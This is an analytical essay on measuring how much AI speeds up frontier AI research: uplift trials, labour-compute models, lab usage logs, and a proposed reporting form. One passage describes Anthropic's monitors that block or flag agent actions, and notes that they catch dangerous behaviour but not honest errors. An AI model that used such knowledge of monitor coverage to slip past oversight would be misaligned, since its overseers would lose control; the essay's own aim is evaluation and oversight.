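If the evaluator chooses the task, participants can't hold back the ones that suit AI. One group works without AI, another works with it, and the AI also attempts the task alone. METR's eight-hour exercise in speeding up a fine-tuning script suits this design. Suppose people without AI make the script 1.5 times as fast in eight hours, and people with AI reach the same speedup in two. Labour uplift for that result is then 4. It could be much lower for a more ambitious target, so the evaluator should compare the groups' progress throughout the exercise. If AI alone does as well as the mixed team, the people are adding little,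 and hiring more of them would not help with that kind of work.

Hours are a poor measure when an agent needs almost no human time but uses a lot of compute. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes how METR converts wages, AI usage and experiment compute into dollars and measures how much improvement that money buys. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

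The forum post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes testing mixed teams on about 50 tasks, replaced every few months, at a cost of about $10,000 per new model. That budget would cover only short tasks, since at $150 an hour, one attempt at each of 50 eight-hour tasks would cost $60,000.

A set task is also new to everyone, whereas researchers in a laboratory know their own code. The 2025 trial found the largest slowdowns on familiar work, so this kind of exercise may overstate uplift in the laboratory.

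### Studying contributions that take months to pay off

All of these studies end when the task does, long before a successor model could benefit. To learn whether AI helps, a laboratory has to measure outcomes that affect the successor model. One is the number of ideas that replicate, meaning that another team finds the same gain on a larger proxy model without knowing whether AI was involved. A later outcome is the set of changes that go into the main training run. The evaluator should add up the logarithms of their compute multipliers instead of counting the changes, because four changes with multipliers of 1.01 help less than one with a multiplier of 1.05.

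Single tasks are too small to randomise for this purpose, because one idea may take dozens of them. Randomising by week gives many comparisons from a few teams, but the effects of AI can carry over into weeks without it. An idea from a week with AI may produce results in a later week without it, and the code that AI wrote stays in use. The evaluator can reduce this carryover by crediting each result to the week in which the idea arose and by leaving a gap between periods with and without AI. Randomising whole projects avoids most of the carryover and works better when ideas take a long time to produce results, but a laboratory has far fewer projects than weeks.

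Hardly any researcher would now give up AI for months. A laboratory could instead give a new model to a random half of its projects first, while the others keep the old one. This would measure how much more the new model helps than the old one, not the total effect of AI. But researchers would give up much less, and the design fits the way companies already introduce models internally.

Every project should get a fixed amount of experiment compute. Otherwise, teams with the better model may launch more experiments and take chips away from the others, which would exaggerate the difference. Competition for places in the main run has the same effect. If the run has room for only ten changes, a success in one group pushes out a change from the other, so reviewers should judge each change against a fixed standard.

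The greatest difficulty is running enough projects. Suppose 20 projects with the old model produce 30 changes that reach the standard, and 20 with the new model produce 45. The ratio is 1.5, but if the counts follow a Poisson distribution, the 95% interval runs from about 0.9 to 2.4. With four times as many projects and the same ratio, it runs from 1.2 to 1.9. Counts from real projects vary more than this, so even a large laboratory might have to pool the results of several model releases.

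The evaluator should write down the outcomes and dates in advance and keep each project in its original group, even if a team breaks the rules. Otherwise, the teams most eager for the new model would end up in the group that has it. After four weeks, the evaluator could count the ideas that pass a small proxy test, and after three months, the ideas that replicate. Adopted ideas can be counted once the laboratory has settled the recipe for its next main run. If the new model doubles the four-week count but leaves adoption unchanged, it has produced more ideas to test without improving the successor. After a few such studies, the laboratory would know what share of early ideas usually survives, and could use the four-week count to estimate how many will survive.

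## From faster researchers to faster progress

A labour uplift of 4 makes a laboratory's models improve less than four times as fast, because experiments still take as long to run and some progress comes from extra chips. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said there was already a backlog of experiments waiting for compute, so extra labour would not speed things up enormously.

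### Combining labour and compute

To convert labour uplift into an acceleration factor, one needs a model of how labour and experiment compute combine. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, set out a simple one in April 2026 in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

software pace = (labour uplift)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Software pace is how fast researchers find new compute multipliers. All three quantities are relative to what they would have been without AI, so if AI doesn't change the amount of experiment compute, that term equals 1.

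The exponents add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes that staff who work *X* times as fast, with *X* times the experiment compute, make software progress *X* times as fast. Greenblatt chose the split between 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute by judgement, and also considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible. One could check the split by asking researchers how much slower they would progress with a tenth of their compute. An answer of 2.8 times would support the compute exponent of 0.45, because 10^0.45 is about 2.8.

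We can also estimate the exponents for compute and labour from how companies divide their research spending. If 1% more compute helps research twice as much as 1% more labour, a company that spends its money well should spend twice as much on compute as on researchers. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that compute takes 59% to 75% of research spending. That suggests an exponent of about two-thirds for compute and one-third for labour. The method fails if laboratories can't buy the mix they want, for example because chips are scarce.

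In this model, labour uplift means that people do everything faster, including thinking and meetings. Hiring four times as many people would help less than a fourfold uplift, because they would have to coordinate and some of their work would overlap.

### From uplift to pace and back

With a labour uplift of 4 and no extra experiment compute, software progress is 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. If software normally supplies 65% of total progress and growth in training compute supplies the other 35%, then

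total pace = 0.65 × 2.14 + 0.35 = 1.74

Greenblatt, who puts software's share of progress at about two-thirds, calculates that total progress would be 1.75 times as fast if staff worked four times as fast. Survey answers from Anthropic's staff about Claude Mythos Preview suggested a fourfold speedup, but Greenblatt doubted it. Greenblatt guessed that staff were about 1.55 times as fast, which would make total progress only about 18% faster.

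The same equations also give the labour uplift needed for a given increase in total progress. For total progress to double, the software pace must be (2 − 0.35)/0.65, or about 2.54. The labour uplift must then be 2.54^(1/0.55), or about 5.4. The table shows how both results change with the assumptions.

| Labour exponent | Software's share of progress | Total pace if labour uplift is 4 | Labour uplift needed to double total pace |
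|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 65% | 1.74 | 5.4 |
| 0.7 | 65% | 2.07 | 3.8 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 1.65 | 6.4 |
| 0.33 | 65% | 1.38 | 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 1.34 | 22 |
| 0.55 | 80% | 1.91 | 4.4 |
| 0.55 | 45% | 1.51 | 8.4 |
| 0.3 | 50% | 1.26 | 39 |

The labour exponent matters most, especially when inferring the uplift from the pace of progress. If an evaluator measures an uplift of 4, total progress is probably 1.3 to 2.1 times as fast. But if they start from the observation that the pace has doubled, they can only narrow the uplift to between about 4 and 22, even if they know software's share.

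Published growth rates suggest that 65% is a high estimate of software's share. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* collects estimates that software efficiency grows 3-fold to 10-fold a year and training compute 4-fold to 5-fold. Effective compute is the product of the two, so their contributions add up on a logarithmic scale. If software efficiency grows 3.5-fold and compute 4.5-fold, software's share is ln 3.5/(ln 3.5 + ln 4.5), or 45%. The full range of estimates gives 41% to 62%. Data on training compute since 2024 are poor, and if its growth has slowed, software's share could be higher.

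Anthropic estimated in the spring that doubling total progress would take an uplift of about 40, roughly ten times what it had observed. Greenblatt thought this was far too high, and understood that the model used by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, requires about 8. Getting 40 from Greenblatt's equations requires combining the lowest exponent with a software share of about half. Anthropic may have meant that its survey would have to show an average of 40, which would correspond to a smaller actual uplift if staff overstate their gains.

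### Why the uplift has to keep growing

These figures are for the moment when progress speeds up. Greenblatt leaves out diminishing returns, which make a faster pace harder to maintain. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so a lab that moves faster runs out of them sooner.

Economists measure this effect with the *return to research*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. Research effort here combines labour and experiment compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the return at about 1, because software efficiency and research effort both roughly tripled each year. Ho and Whitfill's figures for OpenAI's staff and compute give almost the same value. Their estimates from counts of published papers are higher, with very wide ranges.

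With a return of 1, an improvement that doubles software efficiency also doubles the effort needed to keep the same pace. In the example, software efficiency would normally triple in a year but now grows 2.54 times as fast. After three months it is 1.53 times as high as it would have been at the old pace. To sustain the faster pace, research effort then has to be 3.9 times its normal level (2.54 × 1.53), which requires a labour uplift of about 12 instead of 5.4. After six months, the required uplift is about 25. This assumes that staff numbers and experiment compute keep growing at their old rates. With a return of 2, the required uplift would reach 12 only after six months.

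A laboratory can meet this growing requirement if each new model helps researchers sufficiently more than the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calculates how much more each model must help for progress to accelerate without any growth in staff or chips. A 2.7-fold increase in effective compute raises a model's score on Epoch's capabilities index by about 6.5 points. With a return of 1, those 6.5 points must also raise research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point.

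Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, AI's effect on engineers' productivity was not clearly above zero. Even if uplift has since risen to the fourfold gain that staff reported for Mythos Preview, each point added only about 9%. That figure assumes that research effort consists only of labour. With Greenblatt's exponent, a fourfold uplift raises research effort only 2.1-fold, or about 5% per point. Both figures are averages over a period when AI was becoming more useful, so the newest models may add more per point.

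### Cotra's estimate for Anthropic

In November 2026 Cotra worked backwards from METR's finding that Anthropic's capability progress had roughly doubled in speed. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute does not explain the change. If software progress explains the whole speed-up, Anthropic must be finding compute multipliers about 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this range to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

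Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, which gives each an exponent of 0.5. Making software progress 2 to 3 times as fast therefore requires a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times, the square of the speedup. Cotra raises this estimate to about 10 to allow for several months of diminishing returns, and thinks Anthropic probably couldn't have matched such an uplift by hiring any number of people.

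The squaring has the largest effect on the result. A software pace of 2 to 3 requires an uplift of 2.7 to 4.8 if the labour exponent is 0.7, but 8 to 27 if it is one-third. Squaring also magnifies any error in the starting figure. If software supplies 65% of progress, the range of 1.3 to 3 around METR's estimate becomes an uplift of about 2 to 17, before accounting for diminishing returns.

The calculation also depends on how much of the speed-up AI caused. If AI caused only half of the extra progress, it raised the total pace to 1.5 times its earlier level, which would require an uplift of about 3. Tadepalli, a critic of METR's assessment, has used the same model to dispute AI's role.

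The step from 4–9 to 10 is a rough judgement. If the return to research is 1, three months at the doubled pace would already more than double the required uplift. Cotra notes that Anthropic staff informally report an uplift of about 12, close to the calculated figure. This is weak support, since people have overestimated AI's help before and may not mean uplift in the model's strict sense.

### Whether compute is a bottleneck

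The models so far have no upper limit. With a labour exponent of 0.5, a hundredfold uplift always makes software progress ten times as fast, however little compute there is. Many economists would expect labour to become less useful as compute gets relatively scarcer. A more general formula allows for this:

software pace = (½ × *L*^ρ + ½ × *C*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here *L* is labour uplift, *C* is relative experiment compute, and ρ describes how well one can replace the other. As ρ approaches 0, the formula becomes the earlier model with both exponents at 0.5. If ρ is negative, there is a limit to how much labour alone can speed up software progress. With *C* at 1, the limit is about 6 times the normal pace for a ρ of −0.4, and 32 times for −0.2.

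Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue for a low limit in Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. Research needs data from experiments as well as thought, and among the kinds of software they compared, AI had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress. Decades of automating parts of programming had also not led to an explosion in research. They borrow a figure from US manufacturing, where the *elasticity of substitution* between labour and capital is about 0.7. This elasticity measures how far companies shift from one input to the other when relative prices change, and 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. They acknowledge that they know of no good estimate for AI research.

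Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that factory studies typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour by thousands. These studies also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. Over longer periods, companies reorganise around whichever input is plentiful, and Davidson expects AI researchers to do this quickly. Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a laboratory can run more experiments on the same chips. Davidson finds a maximum speed below 10 implausible and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

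The argument that better algorithms let researchers run more experiments works only if small experiments are informative enough. If researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest training runs, better algorithms don't let them run more, because the largest runs grow too. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for near-frontier experiments fell over the past decade without slowing algorithmic progress. However, Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. That amount need not be frontier scale. Training the original transformer, for example, took about 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than a frontier run uses today.

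In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure directly how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. They used 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute got cheaper relative to wages, the companies used more of it per employee. If compute per employee rose by a larger proportion than its relative price fell, labour and compute are good substitutes, with an elasticity above 1. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58. When they replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments, the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without more experiments.

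The data don't show which of these results is right. Whitfill and Wu had no series for research compute, so they set it at one-third of training compute for every company and year. This assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments is constant, and they acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio has changed. The one-third comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. A later Epoch AI estimate, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, is that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. The first estimate is sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. Another method lowers it to 0.89, just below the boundary between substitutes and complements, although Whitfill and Wu describe their results as qualitatively similar under other assumptions.

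Current progress doesn't settle the dispute either, because the rival models still give similar results. At a labour uplift of 4, software progress is 2 times as fast with ρ at 0 and 1.8 times as fast with ρ at −0.4. The value of ρ matters more at higher uplifts, because with ρ at −0.4 total progress could never exceed about four times its normal pace unless compute also grew faster. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. This is evidence against a limit at today's pace, but not against a limit at three or four times the normal pace.

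AI labour also uses chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In Greenblatt's model, software progress is about 5% slower if agents take 10% of a laboratory's experiment compute. An evaluator should subtract that loss from the gain in labour.

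The best test would be for a laboratory to give teams random amounts of labour and compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests using AI labour to make this cheaper, or simply asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute or both. Doubling would help to estimate the exponents but reveal little about a maximum speed. Twice the labour multiplies the software pace by 1.41 with ρ at 0 and by 1.38 with ρ at −0.4, a difference no survey could detect. With ten times the labour, the figures are 3.2 and 2.4. No laboratory has published a randomised experiment of this kind. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) presents an economic model but leaves compute bottlenecks to future research.

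### What forecasters expected in 2025

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed 8 experts on AI forecasting and 10 superforecasters, who have outstanding records in forecasting generally. They estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration, in which effective compute would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median estimate was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought the growth of physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements in post-training were the most likely to do so. Without faster growth in compute, Greenblatt's model requires a labour uplift of about 13 for a threefold pace, before accounting for diminishing returns.

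The forecasters also said how various test results would change their minds. If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%. Scores above human level on RE-Bench's day-long tasks would have changed their forecasts little, since many already expected such scores by 2027. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the expert forecasters thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

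The two groups disagreed far more about what acceleration would do to society. They considered four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of world energy use within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID. The superforecasters' median estimate was below 0.5% for every event, and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or tenfold acceleration raised both groups' estimates but did not close the gap. The experts generally thought a threefold acceleration implied artificial general intelligence. The superforecasters were divided on that, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the worst outcomes.

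The medians are only rough indications because there were 18 participants, and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude. METR's later finding of a doubled pace doesn't resolve the main question, because it concerns one company and a different baseline.

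## Reading a laboratory's own records of AI use

Estimating how much AI speeds up a laboratory requires knowing how much work AI does there, and the laboratory has records of that work long before a successor model exists. Its servers log agent sessions, its code repository records the author of each change, and its job scheduler records who used which chips. These records cover most of the staff every day, whereas a trial or survey usually covers a small group once. But they mainly count activity, and in July 2026 METR described evidence about AI's contribution to research inputs as useful but hard to interpret as a measure of acceleration.

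### Running time and spending

In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, so the figure means 24.8 agent-hours for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains. The total includes agents that run at the same time and subagents, which other agents start.

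This figure measures agents' working time, which is easy to mistake for research output. If a researcher has four agents work on the same bug for two hours and keeps one fix, the figure rises by a full agent-workday. A better model that found the bug in half the time would add only half as much.

Spending also reflects model size, because larger models usually cost more to run. OpenAI values its researchers' agent use at the prices its customers pay. In mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 worth a day, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000 worth. By October the median had reached $2,400, according to OpenAI's November report. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day by then.

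The median shows that heavy use is no longer limited to a few enthusiasts. It doesn't show that agents did four times as much useful work in October as in August, because researchers may have switched to a more expensive model or given agents less valuable tasks. OpenAI also defines "researcher" broadly, to include managers and people who build infrastructure, so an evaluator should ask for separate figures for the teams that work on the next model. If those teams hardly use the system, it can't be contributing much through their daily work, but if they use it heavily, the evaluator still has to find out what they get from it.

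### Which work researchers hand over

For its September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's classification of AI research work, which has six phases:

1. Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
3. Build code and datasets.
4. Run training, evaluations and hardware, and serve models.
5. Analyse experiments, models and outside work.
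6. Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

Output grew in every category between January and August, including code for research and infrastructure, which was already the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring of runs also rose notably. High-level planning remained a very small share of output.

These shares are based on token counts, which measure the length of the output rather than its importance. An agent might use a hundred thousand tokens to write the code for an experiment and a few hundred to recommend abandoning the project. A small share of tokens spent on planning is therefore only weak evidence that AI has little influence on decisions.

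Requests for human help are a useful check because they don't depend on logs of agent activity. At OpenAI, several teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments weren't working. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal channels for technical support also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Better documentation or fewer new staff could also explain the decline, but it fits colleagues' reports that agents are good at fixing problems with research infrastructure. The people who used to answer those questions now have time for other work.

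Experiments relate more directly to the next model. The number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI reached a record in August 2026, in data going back to January 2025. It rose along with Codex use, but OpenAI's compute also grew considerably, and more chips would allow more experiments even without AI. Dividing the number of experiments by the compute used for them removes part of this effect. The evaluator should also track the number of experimenters, because if agents let fifty more people run one small experiment each, the average per person may fall even though the laboratory is running more experiments.

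### How laboratories judge success

OpenAI's November report estimates how often agents complete research tasks without human help. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the type of work. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives rates of 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing inference and serving code, the software that runs finished models.

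According to the September report, OpenAI produced its earlier figures by using an AI classifier to examine the sessions and grouping the tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. Nobody timed people on these tasks. The success rate covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could determine, and its charts omit any point with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

Leaving out uncertain outcomes can greatly change a reported success rate. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 sessions clearly succeed, 300 clearly fail and 400 have no clear outcome. The reported rate, which leaves out those 400, is 50%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 70%. Research with ambiguous results is probably classed as uncertain more often than bug fixes are, so the reported rate may mostly describe work that is easy to check.

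A laboratory's reported success rate also depends on whether it counts tasks in which people intervened. Over the six months before the September report, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. Counting these as successes gives a much higher rate than counting only unaided work. Some interventions are unrelated to mistakes, such as when the researcher changes the goal halfway through.

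The success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers change which tasks they delegate. At OpenAI's success rates for monitoring and serving tasks, an equal mix of the two averages 52%, while a mix that is three-quarters monitoring averages about 66%. This could explain part of the increase since March, because researchers were already using agents more for monitoring by August.

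The opposite can happen when researchers start to trust agents with harder work. Suppose an agent's success rate rises from 40% to 60% on clearly specified tasks and from 10% to 30% on vague ones. Meanwhile, vague tasks grow from a tenth of the total to seven-tenths. The overall rate barely moves, from 37% to 39%, although the agent has improved by 20 percentage points on both kinds of task. To remove this distortion, the evaluator can keep the mix of tasks fixed:

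standardised success rate = *w*₁*s*₁ + *w*₂*s*₂ + … + *wₙsₙ*

Here *sⱼ* is the current success rate on tasks of type *j*, and *wⱼ* is that type's share of all tasks in the starting period. In the example, the standardised rate rises from 37% to 57%. The correction works only if the difficulty of tasks within each type stays about the same over time.

Anthropic defines success more strictly. A Claude model reads each session and counts it as a success only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76% in May 2026. Anthropic warns that changes in workload can move the figures in the short term. The judge is also a version of the system being evaluated, so people should check a random sample of its verdicts.

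Rerunning old sessions with new models avoids the problem of a changing mix. Anthropic selected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It gave models the session up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, judged Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the researcher's choice in 51% of cases and Claude Mythos Preview's in 64%. Every model was tested on the same moments, so a change in delegation can't explain the rise. But the researcher's choice had room for improvement in every case, so the result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better judgement than researchers in general.

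A session can also look successful and still produce poor work. For example, an analysis may contain an error that nobody notices until another team repeats the experiment. Chan and colleagues suggest randomly sampling AI-written code, analyses and monitoring logs and tracking how many have defects, how serious the defects are, and how long they take to find. The laboratory would report these figures separately for different levels of human review. Staff can also describe problems that no single session reveals. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and it becomes unclear what they have been working on.

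### Why lines of code are a poor measure

By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025.

Both this share and the eightfold rise in code merged per engineer can occur without any gain in results. Suppose a team merges 1,000 lines a day, all written by hand. The team keeps writing those lines, and AI adds 7,000 more a day for dashboards, tests and small tools. The team now merges eight times as much code, 87.5% of it written by AI, but the added code has no effect on the next model.

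This is an extreme case. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for the amount of code they write, and it reports large time savings on core work. But it accepts that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Redwood Research guessed in October 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very low value.

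The size of the increase is evidence that engineers are using code differently. A discussion of Kwa's analysis gives the example of an engineer who used to spend half the day coding and who must do a fixed amount of other work for each line. Even if coding took no time, this engineer could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise therefore means that engineers now do less other work per line, or AI has sped up the other work too.

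Estimating the effort behind each contribution is better than counting lines, but it has a similar weakness. Epoch AI examined merged changes to OpenAI's Codex repository and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor produced work that would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. It cautions that longer or more complex contributions aren't necessarily more valuable. OpenAI's November report lists lines of code and experiments as outputs, next to its capabilities index, although what researchers produce in this way is still an input to the next model.

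### Anthropic's measurements of AI-led work, oversight and compute

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026, covers how much AI research AI itself performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its compute. It includes figures on who leads the work instead of how much code the work produces.

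Anthropic uses a scale developed by Epoch AI to rate how involved AI is in a task. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, through assistance, collaboration and AI-led work to AL5, where AI works with no human involvement. At AL4, AI can do most of a task from high-level instructions while people only supervise.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic measured AI involvement in its model-development work. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026, and arranged them in a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much they involved AI, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels of AI involvement. Claude led about 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than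 90% of the work was at the collaboration level or above, and none was fully autonomous.

This is better evidence of automation than a count of lines, because it covers work other than coding and records who is in charge. The increase may look more sudden than it was, because a task counts as AI-led only after it crosses a boundary on the scale, and many tasks that had been approaching that boundary for months could cross it together. The share also depends on how tasks are weighted. If AI leads 26 of 100 categories, but those categories used to take up only 10% of researchers' time, its share is 26% by count and 10% by time. An evaluator should ask for both figures, and should have people classify a sample of tasks without seeing Claude's answers.

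The oversight figures are mainly about safety. One monitoring system checks actions before agents carry them out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions. Another examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. Both systems look for dangerous behaviour, so an honest mistake in a data filter could easily pass them. The low rate of blocked actions is therefore no evidence that the agents' research is sound.

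Anthropic measured its compute use over a single week, 13–20 July. AI-driven research used about 12% of the compute for AI research and development, and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic notes that safety research often needs less compute than training frontier models does, so the 6% isn't a direct measure of its effort on safety.

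A single week may not be typical. A large training run can reduce the share of compute that goes to each other kind of work, even if no one does less of it. OpenAI's restrictions on training in the summer of 2026 also moved compute from one class of models to another within a week. Monthly averages and the change in total compute would be more informative. If the total doubles and the AI-driven share stays at 12%, AI-driven research gets twice as much compute.

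Outsiders can check compute records against other evidence, such as the number of chips and their power use. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls compute one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

### Which of the GovAI metrics concern the next model

In March 2026, Chan and colleagues at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, proposed fourteen metrics, several of which concern oversight or misbehaviour. An evaluator looking for contributions to successor models can start with the metrics that track researchers' time, major decisions, compute and efficiency.

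Software would measure how researchers spend their time by classifying the activity on their screens and reporting the average and median share spent on each kind of work. If people spend less time writing code and running experiments and more time directing agents and checking their output, the shift is strong evidence that AI has taken over some of the work, though company priorities can also change how people spend their time. The software can't record someone thinking about a problem on a walk, and staff may object to it on privacy grounds.

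A company could run a separate survey on AI's role in major decisions that directly shape the successor, such as whether to scale up a training run or how to divide compute among teams. The questions could cover whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis or made a recommendation that people adopted with little change. The company could build this survey into its existing approval process. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

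Compute's share of AI research spending and the number of researchers are easier to collect but harder to interpret. If a laboratory spends $3 billion on compute and $1 billion on staff, compute's share is 75%. Another $1 billion of chips for a larger training run raises it to 80%, even if no more research is automated. A fall in researcher numbers could mean that AI is replacing people, but people may become more valuable until automation is complete, so a stable or growing staff isn't evidence against a large AI contribution.

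Compute efficiency is the closest of these metrics to the quality of the next model. It is the yearly percentage reduction in the compute needed to reach a given score. If a score that took 100 units last year now takes 40, the reduction is 60%, which corresponds to a compute multiplier of 2.5. This metric combines improvements made by people and by AI, so it can't isolate AI's contribution. It also doesn't measure whether the best achievable score has risen.

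### A short reporting form

An outside evaluator could ask a laboratory to fill in the following form. It combines measures that OpenAI and Anthropic already collect with some that Chan and colleagues propose, and adds a record of what goes into the next model.

| Item | Definition to fix in advance | Frequency | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent use | Running time and list-price spending per researcher; median and 90th percentile; subagents included | Monthly | Public |
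| AI-led work | Share at each automation level in each of the six phases, by number of tasks and by the hours people would need | Quarterly | Totals public, details confidential |
| Unaided success | Rate for a fixed mix of tasks; failed, assisted and uncertain sessions shown separately | Monthly | Public |
| Researchers' time | Share of hours spent on each phase, on directing agents and on checking their work | Quarterly | Totals public |
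| Experiments | Completed experiments of a standard size that informed a decision, per unit of experiment compute | Quarterly | Confidential |
| Compute | Shares for main training runs, experiments, internal agents, safety work and customers, plus growth in the total | Monthly | Broad shares public, the rest confidential |
| Major decisions | AI's role in approving training runs and dividing compute | At each decision | Confidential |
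| Changes adopted for the next model | Compute multiplier with its range, date of adoption, and AI's role in the idea, the code and the tests | When the laboratory settles the recipe | Confidential, with a public total |

The last item connects the other records to the next model. If agent use and unaided success both double but the combined multiplier of adopted changes stays the same, the laboratory may be using AI on work that doesn't affect the next model, or the results may not be ready yet. The evaluator can look at the experiments under way to see which is more likely. If the combined multiplier rises and AI had a large role in the new changes, the evaluator has reason to expect a better model before it is trained.

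The laboratory should write down its definitions before it collects the first figures. METR's criticism of Anthropic's survey of 16 researchers showed how much a result can depend on the wording and answer options. Tools and job titles will change, and when this forces a new definition, the laboratory should report figures under both the old and new definitions for at least two periods. It should also state how much AI use its records miss. OpenAI's figures, for instance, cover most but not all use of coding agents, so an apparent rise could mean only that the company has begun to log another tool.

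The evaluator also needs to check the entries, for example by drawing 50 random agent sessions and ten adopted changes each quarter and tracing them back to the original logs. Anthropic's plan to place evaluators from several organisations inside the company would make this possible, because they would have access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

Some of the form has to stay confidential, because competitors could learn what to try from a list of successful changes. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, possibly with published totals for the whole industry. They consider compute distribution, the compute share of spending and AI's role in major decisions good candidates for such reporting. Anthropic published two of its compute shares, which suggests that broad percentages are less sensitive than a full breakdown.

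METR's assessment of Anthropic shows why the two sides should settle these terms before the evaluator sees any data. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it said its redactions targeted information that could speed up other developers. METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended heavily on that material. An evaluator using the form should ask for the same right, and for permission to publish a range for the combined multiplier even when every change behind it remains secret.

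## Looking for a bend in the capability trend

If AI is speeding up a laboratory's research, the laboratory's models should eventually improve faster, and a plot of capability against release date should bend upward. Outsiders can look for this bend in public scores. But it appears late, and noise or a change in the tests can look much the same.

### How an index puts different tests on one scale

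A capabilities index combines many benchmarks through item response theory, a statistical method for comparing people who have sat different exams. It gives each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *a*, gives each model an ability *C*, and assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope sets how quickly scores rise as ability increases.

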